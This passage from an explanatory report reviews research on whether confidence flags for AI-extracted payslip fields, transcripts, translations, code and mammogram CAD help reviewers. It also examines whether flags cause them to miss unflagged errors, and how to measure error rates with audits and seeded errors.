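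Jin and colleagues used Learn-Then-Test with a target error rate of 10%. Thresholds on the models' own signals cleared at most 7.0% of fields. Their combined score, which includes a second model's check of the first, cleared 49% to 72%, depending on the dataset. With a 5% target, it cleared 28% to 68%. These are large gains, but the targets are loose for a bank. Jin and colleagues call a single wrongly approved value a critical financial and compliance error, and at a 10% error rate, 490 approved fields could contain 49 wrong values.

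All such guarantees depend on how the calibration fields relate to later fields. The simple rule needs the two to be exchangeable, meaning they come from the same mix of documents and their order carries no information. A new payslip template or a model upgrade breaks this. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) shows that the rule can also fail without any such change. Gurram had Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 extract 13,859 fields from the text of 800 CORD receipts, and 49.0% of the values were right by automatic comparison with the reference data. Gurram then randomly split the receipts into calibration and test halves 40 times and checked how often the error rate in the test half exceeded the 10% target.

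Errors on the same receipt tended to occur together. A crumpled receipt can cause errors in ten fields at once, and those ten fields provide much less information than ten from separate receipts. Gurram estimated a design effect of 1.84 to 2.45, which means that the calibration set provided only about as much information as a set of independent fields half its size. On an earlier set of 6,901 fields, the simple rule had an average error rate of 10.5% and exceeded the target in half of the splits. With separate thresholds for many small groups of fields, the average rose to 12.2%, and the error rate exceeded the target in 78% of the splits.

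A second failure occurred when Gurram trained a flexible scoring model and set its threshold on the same calibration fields. The system accepted 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of the accepted values were wrong and 95% of the splits missed the target. The scoring model had partly memorised the calibration fields, so its scores looked better on them than on new receipts. With separate receipts for the two steps, the system accepted 26.6% of fields with an error rate of 9.2%.

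Tied scores caused the third. One input to Gurram's score was accidentally zero for every field, and the number of distinct scores in the calibration set fell from 1,702 on the earlier data to 257. A threshold accepts or rejects all fields with the same score together. The smallest group it could accept had 245 fields and an error rate of 11.4%, so no threshold met the target. Any coarse score carries this risk, including a language model's stated confidence. Another Anthropic model, claude-haiku-4-5, used only 13 different confidence values.

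After fixing these problems, Gurram compared guarantees of increasing strictness at the 10% target:

| What the guarantee covers | Fields accepted | Wrong among accepted | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average over many calibration sets | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| 90% confidence, with a correction for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
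| 90% confidence, if documents are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The first row uses a stronger scoring model than the others, so the better guarantee explains only part of the fall in accepted fields. The method in the last row makes the only assumption that fits the data, and its guarantee covers the average error rate per document. With that method, the system accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 splits. A company that uses the first row's method has close to an even chance of exceeding its target. It would also send 68% of fields to reviewers. Those fields contain about 94% of all errors, but flag recall is this high mainly because the software is wrong so often that most fields need review.

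Gurram also had three people check 149 accepted fields without seeing the automatic verdicts. They found two errors, a rate of 1.3% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 4.8%). Gurram attributes the gap between this and the 10% target to the automatic labels, because 21% of the values labelled wrong were right. That alone would lower an error rate of 9.7% only to about 7.7%. The mislabelled values may plausibly be concentrated among the high scores, but the audit is too small to confirm this. The measured error rate for accepted fields can evidently differ several-fold depending on who or what judges the values.

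### Errors the model repeats every time

Agreement between repeated runs exposes only the errors that vary from run to run. If a model misreads a blurred digit the same way in half of its runs, five runs will all give the wrong value about 3% of the time. If it does so in 95% of its runs, all five will be wrong 77% of the time. Running the model 20 times would estimate that 95% more precisely, but this doesn't help the reviewer, because the wrong value would still appear in 19 of the runs on average.

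Jin and colleagues found that many extraction errors repeat across runs. Agreement over five runs had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.73, no better overall than asking the model once for its confidence, and it cleared at most 0.4% of fields at the 10% target. A model that mistakes the print date in a footer for the issue date, for example, has misunderstood the form and will probably misunderstand it again on the next run. Jin and colleagues compare two models from different developers because the second may not make the same mistake, but this can't catch errors that both models make.

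Outside document extraction, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, sought to highlight doubtful spans, short stretches of an AI answer that each make one claim, without having to generate many answers. They trained a small network to predict each claim's uncertainty from the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer. To get the training targets, they generated one main answer and 20 others for each prompt, and another language model judged whether each of the 20 supported or contradicted each claim in the main answer. A claim's uncertainty was the share of contradictions among the answers that either supported or contradicted it.

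Five people judged 2,000 spans from answers by the model Qwen3-14B and found 18.6% of them wrong. Among the 80% of spans with the lowest predicted uncertainty, 10.5% were still wrong. Those figures imply that highlighting the other 20% would mark about 55% of the errors and leave 45% unmarked, and that about half of the highlighted spans would be wrong. This uncertainty method still beat every other method in the comparison. By the break-even formula, highlighting with that recall reduces missed errors only if the fall in the share of unmarked errors that readers catch is less than about 1.2 times the rise in the share of marked errors they catch.

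The method could not detect some of the remaining errors. Among the claims that the 20 answers contradicted least, people still judged 5.8% wrong. Zhang and colleagues write that their labels miss false claims that recur identically across samples, so training on those labels does not teach a network to flag them. They warn that readers may rely too much on unflagged spans. The numbers support this warning, although they measure the scores rather than readers' behavior.

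### Why correction logs understate confident errors

Most companies already keep a log of every change their reviewers make, but an error rate calculated from it will be too low if reviewers miss errors, because the log contains only the errors they noticed. If reviewers catch 30% of the batch's 16 unflagged errors, as on the screen with the severe loss of attention, the log will contain 4.8 of them on average. Dividing by the 900 unflagged values gives an error rate of about 0.5%, when the true rate is 1.8%.

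The log also overstates the share of errors that get flagged. On the same screen, reviewers catch 90% of the 24 flagged errors, or 21.6. The log contains 26.4 errors in total, so a manager would put flag recall at 82% instead of 60%. This bias grows as reviewers miss more of the unflagged errors. If they came to trust unflagged values so much that they caught only 10% of the errors in them, the log would show an error rate below 0.2%, and someone might take this as a reason to lower the threshold and flag even fewer fields.

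A guarantee on selective risk gives no protection if its labels come from such a log. With 4.8 apparent errors in 900 fields, the threshold rule gives 5.8/901, or 0.6%, so the system appears to meet a 1% target when its true error rate is well above that. Jin and colleagues suggest that banks can train and calibrate their scoring models on large archives of approved documents. Those archives have the same weakness wherever reviewers saw the software's values already filled in. Any confident error they missed is labeled correct in the training data, and the next scoring model may learn to be confident about it.

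### Random samples and seeded errors

The most direct remedy is to have someone independently check a random sample of unflagged fields. The checker should read each value from the image and type it in before seeing what the software extracted. Otherwise, the checker will be as tempted as a reviewer to agree with the software. The check should also use the software's original output, because a reviewer may have corrected the value since. Jin and colleagues point out that financial institutions already have to check samples of processed items, including automatically approved ones, so some of this work may only need a better design.

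Finding no errors doesn't mean that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent fields is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which Lonkar states as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 fields without an error, the limit is 1.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of fields gives nearly the same answer. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company would need about 2,995 fields without an error.

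In the example batch, a sample of 300 unflagged fields would contain about five errors on average, and would contain none less than 1% of the time. Five errors in 300 give an estimated error rate of 1.7%, with an upper limit of about 3.5%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the log's 0.5% is probably too low.

The arithmetic assumes independent fields. If the 300 fields come from a few dozen payslips and the design effect is 2, they count as only 150, and the limit after a sample with no errors is 2.0%. Taking one field from each of 300 documents avoids most of this problem, although Lonkar warns that invoices from the same supplier's template aren't independent either. The limit also applies only to the mix of fields in the sample. A company that wants the same assurance for bank account numbers needs to sample 300 bank account numbers.

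A random sample measures how often the software is wrong. A company could also use it to measure the reviewers, by checking how many of the sample's errors they fixed in the finished record, but five errors are far too few for a useful catch rate. Lonkar proposes measuring how often reviewers accept known machine errors, but doesn't specify how to present those errors. One way is to put wrong values into unflagged fields on purpose, record how many the reviewers catch, and restore the right values before anyone uses the data.

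Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 100 seeded errors, for an estimated catch rate of 30% and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 39%. The company can then correct its logged error rate of 0.53% by dividing it by 0.30, which gives 1.8%. Using the ends of the interval instead gives a range of 1.4% to 2.5%. This only works if seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Random typing mistakes would probably be too easy, since a garbled employer's name stands out more than a print date in the issue-date field. Real confident errors from the random sample make better seeds, provided they go to reviewers who haven't already seen them.

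Seeds also have to be rare, because reviewers who expect errors check more closely than usual. At one seed per 100 unflagged fields, the error rate among those fields rises from 1.8% to about 2.8%, and reviewers have to go through 10,000 fields to produce 100 results.

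## Experiments that mark uncertain words and passages

Checking speech transcripts, machine translations and AI-written text is much like checking data extracted from a payslip. The software has a score for each word or phrase, and a person has to find the mistakes. Several experiments in these fields have compared marked text with plain text, but most report a single result for all errors. An experiment from 2008 comes closest to measuring attentional narrowing directly.

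### Underlined errors in dictated text

In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008), Vertanen and Kristensson had 16 people dictate newswire passages of about 20 words and then find the speech recognition software's mistakes. The software made 8.5 errors per 100 words. Each person dictated 20 passages with confidence marks and 20 without. The marks underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger red for lower confidence. Where a word might be missing, the screen showed an underlined gap that grew wider as confidence fell.

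The original passage disappeared before participants began checking. When they clicked on anything they thought was wrong, the software immediately replaced it with the true text. Participants didn't have to type corrections, so the results measure only whether they noticed errors.

Words that scored above 0.9 had an underline too pale to notice, so errors among them were effectively confident errors. The last column gives the p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if underlining had no effect.

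| Errors | Caught in plain text | Caught with underlining | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81% | 84% | .388 |
| Score of 0.9 or below, visibly underlined | 81% | 92% | .001 |
| Score above 0.9, not visibly underlined | 82% | 71% | .085 |

In plain text, people caught high-confidence errors as often as the others, so these errors were not inherently harder to see. The 21-point gap on the marked screen therefore seems to come from the underlining. But only the increase in detection of underlined errors is statistically significant. The decrease for errors that were not underlined could be due to chance, and Vertanen and Kristensson looked for it only after finding no overall effect.

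Underlining raises the catch rate for flagged errors by 11 points and lowers it for unflagged errors by 11 points, so the break-even flag recall is 11 / (11 + 11), or 50%. The overall catch rate of 84% is an average of 92% for flagged errors and 71% for unflagged ones, weighted by the share of errors in each group, so the actual flag recall is (84 − 71) / (92 − 71), or about 62%. At that recall, a person checking 400 dictated words with 34 errors would find about 2.3 more of the 21 flagged errors with underlining and 1.4 fewer of the 13 unflagged ones, a net gain of less than one error. These are calculations from the published averages, not results that Vertanen and Kristensson report.

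The 95% confidence interval for the loss, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 24. At a loss of 24 points, the break-even recall would be 69% and the underlining would have done more harm than good. A larger experiment could have narrowed this range. The 16 participants met only about 200 confident errors in each condition, while the standard formula requires about 290 to detect a fall from 80% to 70%.

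Vertanen and Kristensson think it plausible that participants trusted the underlining and stopped actively checking the other words. Zhang and colleagues later warned of the same risk with unflagged claims in AI answers. The red lines may also have drawn participants' attention, and the experiment can't separate this effect from trust in the underlining. Lack of time is a less likely cause because participants set their own pace, although the instructions asked them to be quick as well as accurate. They took slightly longer with underlining, at 9.7 seconds per passage instead of 9.0.

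Underlining didn't make participants click on correct words more often. They averaged 4.1 such clicks with underlining and 5.4 without, a difference that could easily be chance. As on a review screen, they could discover false flags but got no feedback about the errors they had missed.

### When gains and losses cancel out

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, repeated the comparison with a modern speech recogniser. Thirty-six native German speakers corrected transcripts of three-minute recordings produced by OpenAI's Whisper, which made about 6 errors per 100 words. Each recording played only once, and participants typed corrections as they listened. Each person corrected text with no underlines, with wavy red underlines beneath about 4% of the words, and with the same underlines beneath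 13% to 21%.

Participants' corrections reduced the error rate by 47% in plain text, 48% with sparse underlining and 45% with dense underlining. These differences are well within chance. With sparse underlining, however, the odds that a participant changed an error were 2.64 times as high if it was underlined. If half of the errors were underlined and participants corrected 48% overall, they would have changed about 60% of the underlined errors and 36% of the others.

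The highlighted errors may have been easier to notice anyway, so that gap doesn't show that underlining had any effect. Kuhn and colleagues don't report how often people working with plain text corrected the same two groups of errors, so their study has no separate measure of how highlighting affected the correction of unflagged errors.

The researchers measured how well confidence scores pick out errors, using nine speech recognition systems and 90 English recordings. For each transcript, they chose the confidence threshold that worked best, which a company could not do without already knowing the errors. Even so, average flag recall ranged from 36% to 64% between systems, and average flag precision from 41% to 55%. These figures exclude 7,489 words that were missing from the transcripts and so had no confidence score. A payslip field that the software fails to find can also lack a score.

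If users of these nine systems gained 11 points on flagged errors and lost 11 on unflagged ones, as in the dictation experiment, highlighting would lower the overall catch rate by about 3 points for the system with the worst recall and raise it by about 3 for the one with the best. For Whisper, with a recall of 54%, the gain would be about 1 point. An experiment with 36 people could hardly detect a change that small. The result is therefore what one would expect whether highlighting had no effect or caused substantial attentional narrowing.

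Dense underlining marked more words but seems to have guided people less. The odds ratio fell to 1.31, which is not distinguishable from no effect. Since only about 6% of the words were wrong, more than half of the underlined words must have been right. Of the 16 participants who commented on the underlining, ten found it irritating and seven said they had ignored it after a while. Vertanen and Kristensson had suspected a similar problem in an earlier experiment by Suhm, Myers and Waibel, in which a recogniser got 25% of words wrong and highlighting made no difference to the speed of correction. They argued that with so many marks, users would probably ignore them and check everything.

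### A warning about a whole sentence

A mark can also cover a whole sentence without showing which words are doubtful. Nowrin and Vertanen (2025), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, tested this with sound, for use when people can't look at a screen. Forty-eight online participants spoke a sentence, heard a synthetic voice read back the recogniser's version once, and decided whether it was right. The software treated a sentence as doubtful if its confidence score was below 0.93. In a pilot, this threshold flagged 85% of the sentences with errors and 25% of those without.

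Participants judged 85% of sentences correctly when the voice slowed down only for doubtful ones. They judged 80% correctly when every sentence played at normal speed, 79% when a beep announced the doubtful ones, and 76% when every sentence played slowly. Only the difference between 85% and 76% was significant, not the one between 85% and 80%, which matters most here.

The beep gave participants the same information as the selective slowing but didn't help, so knowing which sentences were doubtful probably wasn't enough. Slow speech alone didn't help either. The advantage of selective slowing may come from combining the two, which gives listeners extra time where they need it, or it may be chance. The breakdown by sentence type is also hard to interpret. For sentences of common words, the published tests show a highly significant difference between 84.7% and 83.5%, but none between 90.9%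 and 82.5%.

These percentages combine correct answers about faulty sentences with correct answers about good ones, so they don't measure the share of faulty sentences caught. Nowrin and Vertanen give no separate figure for faulty sentences that the voice read at normal speed. These would be the confident errors, about 15% of all faulty sentences if the pilot is representative.

A payslip-level flag would work similarly, because the reviewer would know to take care but not where. It couldn't draw attention from one field to another on the same page, but the reviewer would still have to find the error. Across all conditions in this experiment, participants correctly located only 49% of the recogniser's errors, and only 2% of the words it had added.

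### Where translators make their changes

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied professional translators who corrected machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. In the main task, 12 translators worked from English into Italian and 12 from English into Dutch. For each language, three translators had plain text, and three had each of these kinds of highlight:

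- Consensus highlights marked text that at least two of three other professionals had changed, and so represented something close to the best case.
- Trained-model highlights came from XCOMET, a model that had learned from human annotations of translation errors.
- Uncertainty highlights came from the translation model itself. The software ran it ten times with random parts switched off and marked the words whose probabilities varied most.

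Translators changed highlighted text two to almost five times as often as unhighlighted text. This alone is weak evidence that showing the highlights had an effect, since good highlights mark places that translators would change anyway. Sarti and colleagues therefore took the edits made by translators who had seen plain text and counted how many fell where each set of highlights would have been. The difference between this figure and the one for translators who saw the highlights is an estimate of the effect of showing them.

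The inside rates below are published. The outside rates come from dividing each inside rate by the published ratio between the two.

| Language and highlights | Inside: plain text | Inside: highlights shown | Outside: plain text | Outside: highlights shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, consensus | 28% | 26% | 11% | 6% |
| Dutch, trained model | 28% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 22% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
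| Italian, consensus | 18% | 37% | 3% | 8% |
| Italian, trained model | 14% | 28% | 4% | 14% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 11% | 25% | 4% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of characters that translators changed. In Dutch, translators with highlights changed slightly less text inside the marked passages than those without, and a third to almost a half less outside them, which is consistent with attentional narrowing. In Italian, translators with highlights changed much more text everywhere, including roughly three times as much outside the marks.

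Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the contrast, and note that it held for all the translators in each language. But every comparison within a language uses the same three translators, who worked without highlights, as its baseline. On plain text, the Dutch baseline group changed 14% of characters and the Italian group 5%, while the groups with highlights were closer together, at 9% to 11% for Dutch and 12% to 16% for Italian. Individual editing habits could account for much of this pattern. One of the three Dutch translators without highlights changed 32% of the characters in the social media posts, and another changed 7%. Replacing one heavy or light editor in the baseline could have reduced or eliminated the apparent narrowing of the gap between languages.

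An edit also doesn't always correct an error. A translator who changes less outside the highlights may be missing errors or leaving acceptable wording alone, and researchers can't tell which without knowing where the errors are.

### Planted errors in the translations

Sarti and colleagues put 13 critical errors into the translations, such as a swapped number, a wrong acronym or a deleted "not". Professional translators changed 44% of these errors when working with plain text and 60% to 63% when working with highlights, depending on the kind of highlight. Yet most said that the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

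The appendix lists each planted error, whether each kind of highlight covered it, and how many translators changed it. The uncertainty highlights covered every planted error in both languages, so that condition has no unflagged errors to study. The consensus highlights missed only one error in both languages, and the published figures combine it with another error in the same sentence. That leaves the trained-model highlights, which marked 62% of the planted errors. The counts here are calculated from the published percentages, with six translators per error in each condition.

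| Planted errors, by trained-model highlight | Changed in plain text | Changed with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in both languages (6 errors) | 22 of 36 | 28 of 36 |
| Marked in one language only (3 errors) | 5 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Marked in neither language (2 errors) | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Two acronyms in one sentence, one marked in Italian and one in neither language | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

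Translators missed unmarked errors slightly more often when other text was highlighted, but this result comes from only two errors, which showed opposite effects. All six translators with plain text changed the first error, an added piece of text, but only three of the six with highlights did. A difference of this size would arise by chance fairly often in groups this small. One translator changed the second error, a wrong acronym, in plain text, and two changed it with highlights. Everyone overlooked both acronyms in the last row in plain text, but translators caught them more often with highlights, even though most of the possible marks were missing.

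So the planted errors show a probable benefit for marked errors and almost nothing about unmarked ones. A broader check gives a less favourable picture of highlighting overall. Other translators assessed 148 passages and counted the major errors that remained after editing:

| Language | Before editing | Plain text | Consensus | Uncertainty | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 55 | 19 | 6 | 42 | 28 |
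| Dutch | 39 | 24 | 32 | 18 | 30 |

Across both languages, translators left 43 major errors with no highlights, 38 with consensus highlights, 60 with uncertainty highlights and 58 with highlights from the trained model. The Italian translators who saw uncertainty highlights changed far more text than those who saw none, yet left more than twice as many major errors. Three translators per condition in each language are too few to establish that automatic highlights do harm. But given these totals, the results for 13 planted errors, most of which the software flagged, don't prove that highlights make translations safer.

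After noticing errors that the highlights had missed, some translators reported "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence", which would prevent their checking from narrowing to the highlighted text. The students in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues responded similarly to an alarm that often missed failures. This response depends on noticing the misses, which is easier for a professional reading a faulty sentence than for a reviewer looking at a plausible number.

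### What a mark means in computer code

The marks in these experiments were meant to show where an error was likely. When a language model writes freely, its token probabilities may measure something else. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer corrected three short Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex model, with up to ten minutes per program.

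One program had no highlights. Another had highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a probability below 0.694, and the third had them on tokens that programmers were likely to change. To find the likely changes, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to fix the same programs, with six working on each. They highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed. The two methods marked almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters. The programs and kinds of highlight varied at random between participants.

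| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely to be changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens changed | | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Other tokens changed | 20.7% | 19.1% | 12.9% |

Programmers were significantly faster when the highlights marked likely changes than when they marked improbable tokens. The differences in tests passed were not significant (p = .145), though they look large. Highlighting improbable tokens had no measurable benefit over showing the code without highlights.

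A low generation probability often means only that the model had several good ways to continue. A new variable can have any of a dozen sensible names, so each name has a low probability although none is wrong. In one program, the probability highlights marked the correct keyword "def" and missed obvious mistakes, including the uncapitalised "true" and "false", which Python does not accept. This should be less of a problem for extracted fields, since a value such as 18 hours of overtime has few correct alternatives. But a model may split its probability between two acceptable ways of writing a date, and the reviewer would then see a flag on a correct value.

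The last row of the table compares different sets of tokens, so it can't show whether highlights caused attentional narrowing. With highlights on likely changes, programmers altered 12.9% of the other tokens. The 20.7% for the plain screen covers all tokens, including the ones most in need of a change, so it would be higher than 12.9% even if highlights had no effect. A fair comparison would use the projection method from the translation study to measure how often programmers with plain code changed the tokens that would not have been highlighted.

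One of the programs, which was supposed to convert numbers to base 7, happened to contain an unmarked error. The likely-change highlight marked a superfluous "0". Deleting it made the program pass every unit test, but the program would still fail in one unusual case that the tests didn't cover. A programmer who fixed the highlighted character and saw all the tests pass had little reason to look further. The study measured accuracy as the share of tests passed, so this measure can't be used to tell who noticed the remaining fault. None of the main measures was the rate at which programmers caught unmarked errors.

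The likely-change highlights are also close to a best case, since they came from people who had already corrected the same programs. In a 2022 workshop version of the study, Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote that it was still unknown whether faster work and more targeted edits would lead to more accurate oversight and less automation bias. They expected that a general model could learn to predict likely changes from users' edits to code suggestions. Such a model would have the same weakness as reviewers' correction logs.

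### Coloured numbers in product search

The largest benefit came in an experiment where the software flagged the error it was designed to make. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between two cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space relative to its length, and participants could look up the measurements with a search tool based on a language model.

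An initial experiment with 90 people did not use colours to mark uncertainty. For one car, the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for the space with the seats folded down. In the comparison that included this car, 47% of people using the language model chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine. The wrong number was far too small for a car of that size, but nobody who saw it asked about the same measurement again. Extraction software makes the same kind of mistake as the model when it takes a value from the wrong column of a payslip.

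In the follow-up, 120 people made three such choices. One group saw answers without any coloring. Another saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less and in green otherwise. A further group saw the same red coloring but no green. For the first two choices, the researchers gave the model the true measurements, so its answers were mostly right and had high confidence. For the last choice, they left the measurements out of the first query, and the model often gave a wrong answer with low confidence.

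On that last choice, 26% of people shown plain answers picked the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. Both gains were significant and came largely from people who saw a red number and searched again. Among people in the coloured groups who had asked for the whole comparison in one query, 5 of 24 made a meaningful follow-up query on the second choice, where the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third. In the plain group, 2 of 19 did so each time.

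The test's design meant that a wrong answer would usually be red, so the experiment can measure how much flags help with flagged errors but not how they affect unflagged ones. It does not show how people would treat a wrong number in green, or an uncoloured wrong number on a screen where other numbers were red. Spatharioti and colleagues present the colours as a way to reduce overreliance, which is a fair reading for low-confidence errors.

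The second choice does give weak evidence about unflagged answers. People in the coloured groups made follow-up queries after 21% of correct, mostly high-confidence answers, compared with 11% in the plain group, so the colours evidently did not make people check such answers less. But the numbers are small, and the plain group checked so rarely that there was little room for checking to drop. The low starting point, 26% compared with 81% in the dictation experiment, may also be why the benefit was so large.

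### From running text to payslip fields

None of these experiments used extracted fields, and their results may be a poor guide to them. A person checking a transcript or translation usually reads all of it and notices many errors because the grammar or meaning is wrong. A payslip reviewer can skip the unflagged fields, and a misread number often looks as plausible as the right one, so the loss on unflagged fields could well be greater than the 11 points in the dictation experiment.

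Payslip reviewers can see the original on the screen, whereas participants in the dictation experiment had to compare the text with their memory of what they had said. Showing an image beside each value should help reviewers who compare the two catch more errors, but it won't help them catch errors in fields they skip.

Unflagged errors were also more common in dictation, where about 3.4% of the words without a visible underline were wrong, compared with 1.8% of unflagged fields in the example batch. Vigilance could therefore fall further in document review than it did in a 45-minute session with short passages.

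The projection method would be easy to use for fields, because extraction software can record scores without showing them. A company could hide the flags from half of its reviewers, record which fields the software would have flagged, and compare how often each group changed values in those fields and in the rest. As in the translation study, a lower rate of changes in unflagged fields would not prove that reviewers were missing more errors. The company would need to include some documents whose true values it already knew, and have enough reviewers in each group that one unusually thorough person could not determine the result.

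## Missed targets outside marked areas in radiology and visual search

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious regions of a medical image for a radiologist to inspect. US regulators approved it for mammograms in 1998. Researchers have far more evidence on how radiologists use partly marked displays than on how document reviewers do.

Most of the terms for extracted fields also apply here. The share of cancers that the software marks is its flag recall, and an unmarked cancer is equivalent to a confident error. Radiologists call the reader's catch rate sensitivity, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears. But a radiologist has to find a cancer before judging it, while a payslip form lists the fields to check. Cancers are also rare, typically appearing in fewer than 1% of cases according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection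 to find low prevalence cancers*, and people miss a large proportion of targets that are this rare.

### Good marks and bad marks

Zheng and colleagues (2001) had seven radiologists read 209 digitised mammograms in five display modes. One mode had no marks. The other four marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The best marks improved the radiologists' performance, but with poorer marks they missed more abnormalities in unmarked areas.

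Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, used the same five combinations with a single radiologist, who ignored every marked region and reported only what was suspicious elsewhere. The radiologist found 76% of abnormalities when the images had no marks, but only 43% to 60% of the unmarked abnormalities when marks were shown, depending on the mode.

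Part of that drop may have occurred because the unmarked abnormalities were harder to see to begin with. The 76% covers all 95 abnormalities, while the lower figures cover only those without a mark, about ten of them at a recall of 90%. But the number of false marks also mattered. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 per image reduced detection in the unmarked areas, even though the same abnormalities were presumably unmarked at both rates. The reader had no reason to inspect the marks or to trust their absence, so the marks were probably a distraction. False marks didn't help this reader, though they might in principle make people more suspicious of everything on the screen.

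### The same cancers with and without CAD

Taplin and colleagues (2006) avoided the problem of harder lesions by measuring how often radiologists found the same lesions without CAD. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms once with CAD and once without, six months apart. Two thirds of the mammograms came from women who developed breast cancer within two years. The table covers cancers diagnosed within the first year.

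| Cancers | Found without CAD | Found with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Marked by CAD | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Not marked by CAD | 37.4% | 30.1% |

The effect of CAD differed significantly between marked and unmarked lesions, although it appeared to make no difference overall. Cancers diagnosed in the second year showed a similar pattern.

With CAD, radiologists found marked cancers 53 percentage points more often than unmarked ones, but the gap was already 45 points without CAD because the software and the radiologists had trouble with the same cancers. The marks added only about 8 points, nearly all because detection of unmarked cancers fell by 7.3 points.

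By the break-even formula, the software would have to mark about 95% of the cancers for a gain of 0.4 points to offset a loss of 7.3. The required share is this high because correct marks added almost nothing. The same could be true for document reviewers if they would have noticed most of the flagged errors anyway.

### Current AI marks

The largest loss comes from a study of newer software, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they interpreted the same cases with a commercial system from Lunit, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

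The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these without AI and 39% with it, a fall from 10 cancers to between 5 and 6. The AI had marked the other 26 of the 40 cancers in the set, a flag recall of 65%. At that recall, readers would have to gain about 17 percentage points on the marked cancers to offset a 32-point loss on the unmarked ones, which is possible only if they found less than about 83% of the marked cancers without AI.

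Automation bias would explain the fall, but so would a general reluctance to recall women for further tests. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer women in both groups of cases where the AI was wrong. The AI round always came second, and readers may have become more cautious about recalling anyone by then, which would explain both changes. If readers caught the marked cancers at the same or a higher rate in the AI round, that would rule out a general reluctance to recall.

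The scores may also have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with three AI marks, two scored 35% and one 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, and only two did with it. A low suspicion score beside a mark can apparently make readers less worried than they would be without AI, which was appropriate in this healthy case.

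### Where radiologists look

Eye tracking can show whether marks draw attention away from the rest of the image. Taib and colleagues found that readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) per second on the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 without AI. Fixations also became 0.02 seconds shorter, but the sources differ on where. AuntMinnie reports this for the missed cancers, and the researchers' abstract reports it for the healthy cases with false marks.

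AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* concludes that readers' visual search contracted. These numbers only weakly support this. A 6% fall in the rate of fixations is little evidence of how much of the breast readers looked at, and it seems too small to explain why they found nearly half as many of the cancers. Some readers may have looked at a cancer, noticed it had no mark and decided it was harmless.

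Gommers, Verboom and colleagues measured visual search more directly in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). Twelve radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer. With AI, the share of the breast within 2.5 degrees of a fixation fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, while the time spent looking at the lesion rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Total reading time hardly changed. Radiologists became better at separating cancers from healthy cases (the AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97). The share of cancers they caught rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .06).

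Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which it is when the software has marked the right place. When it hasn't, spending less time on the rest of the breast is attentional narrowing. The study gives one catch rate for all cancers, so it doesn't show whether radiologists missed more of the unmarked ones. Radiologists can also check parts of the image without looking directly at them. Without AI, they caught more than 80% of cancers with fixations near only a ninth of the breast, so they must rely heavily on peripheral vision.

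Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues got the opposite result for gaze in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026). Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around suspicious areas and at least two weeks later without them. The researchers drew or selected the boxes to simulate software with a flag recall of 80%, and told the radiologists that figure. On images with a correctly marked lesion, the radiologists looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs with the boxes than without them, and took about 5 seconds longer. Similarly, AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that CAD directed readers of colon scans to polyps sooner but made them spend more time on the scans.

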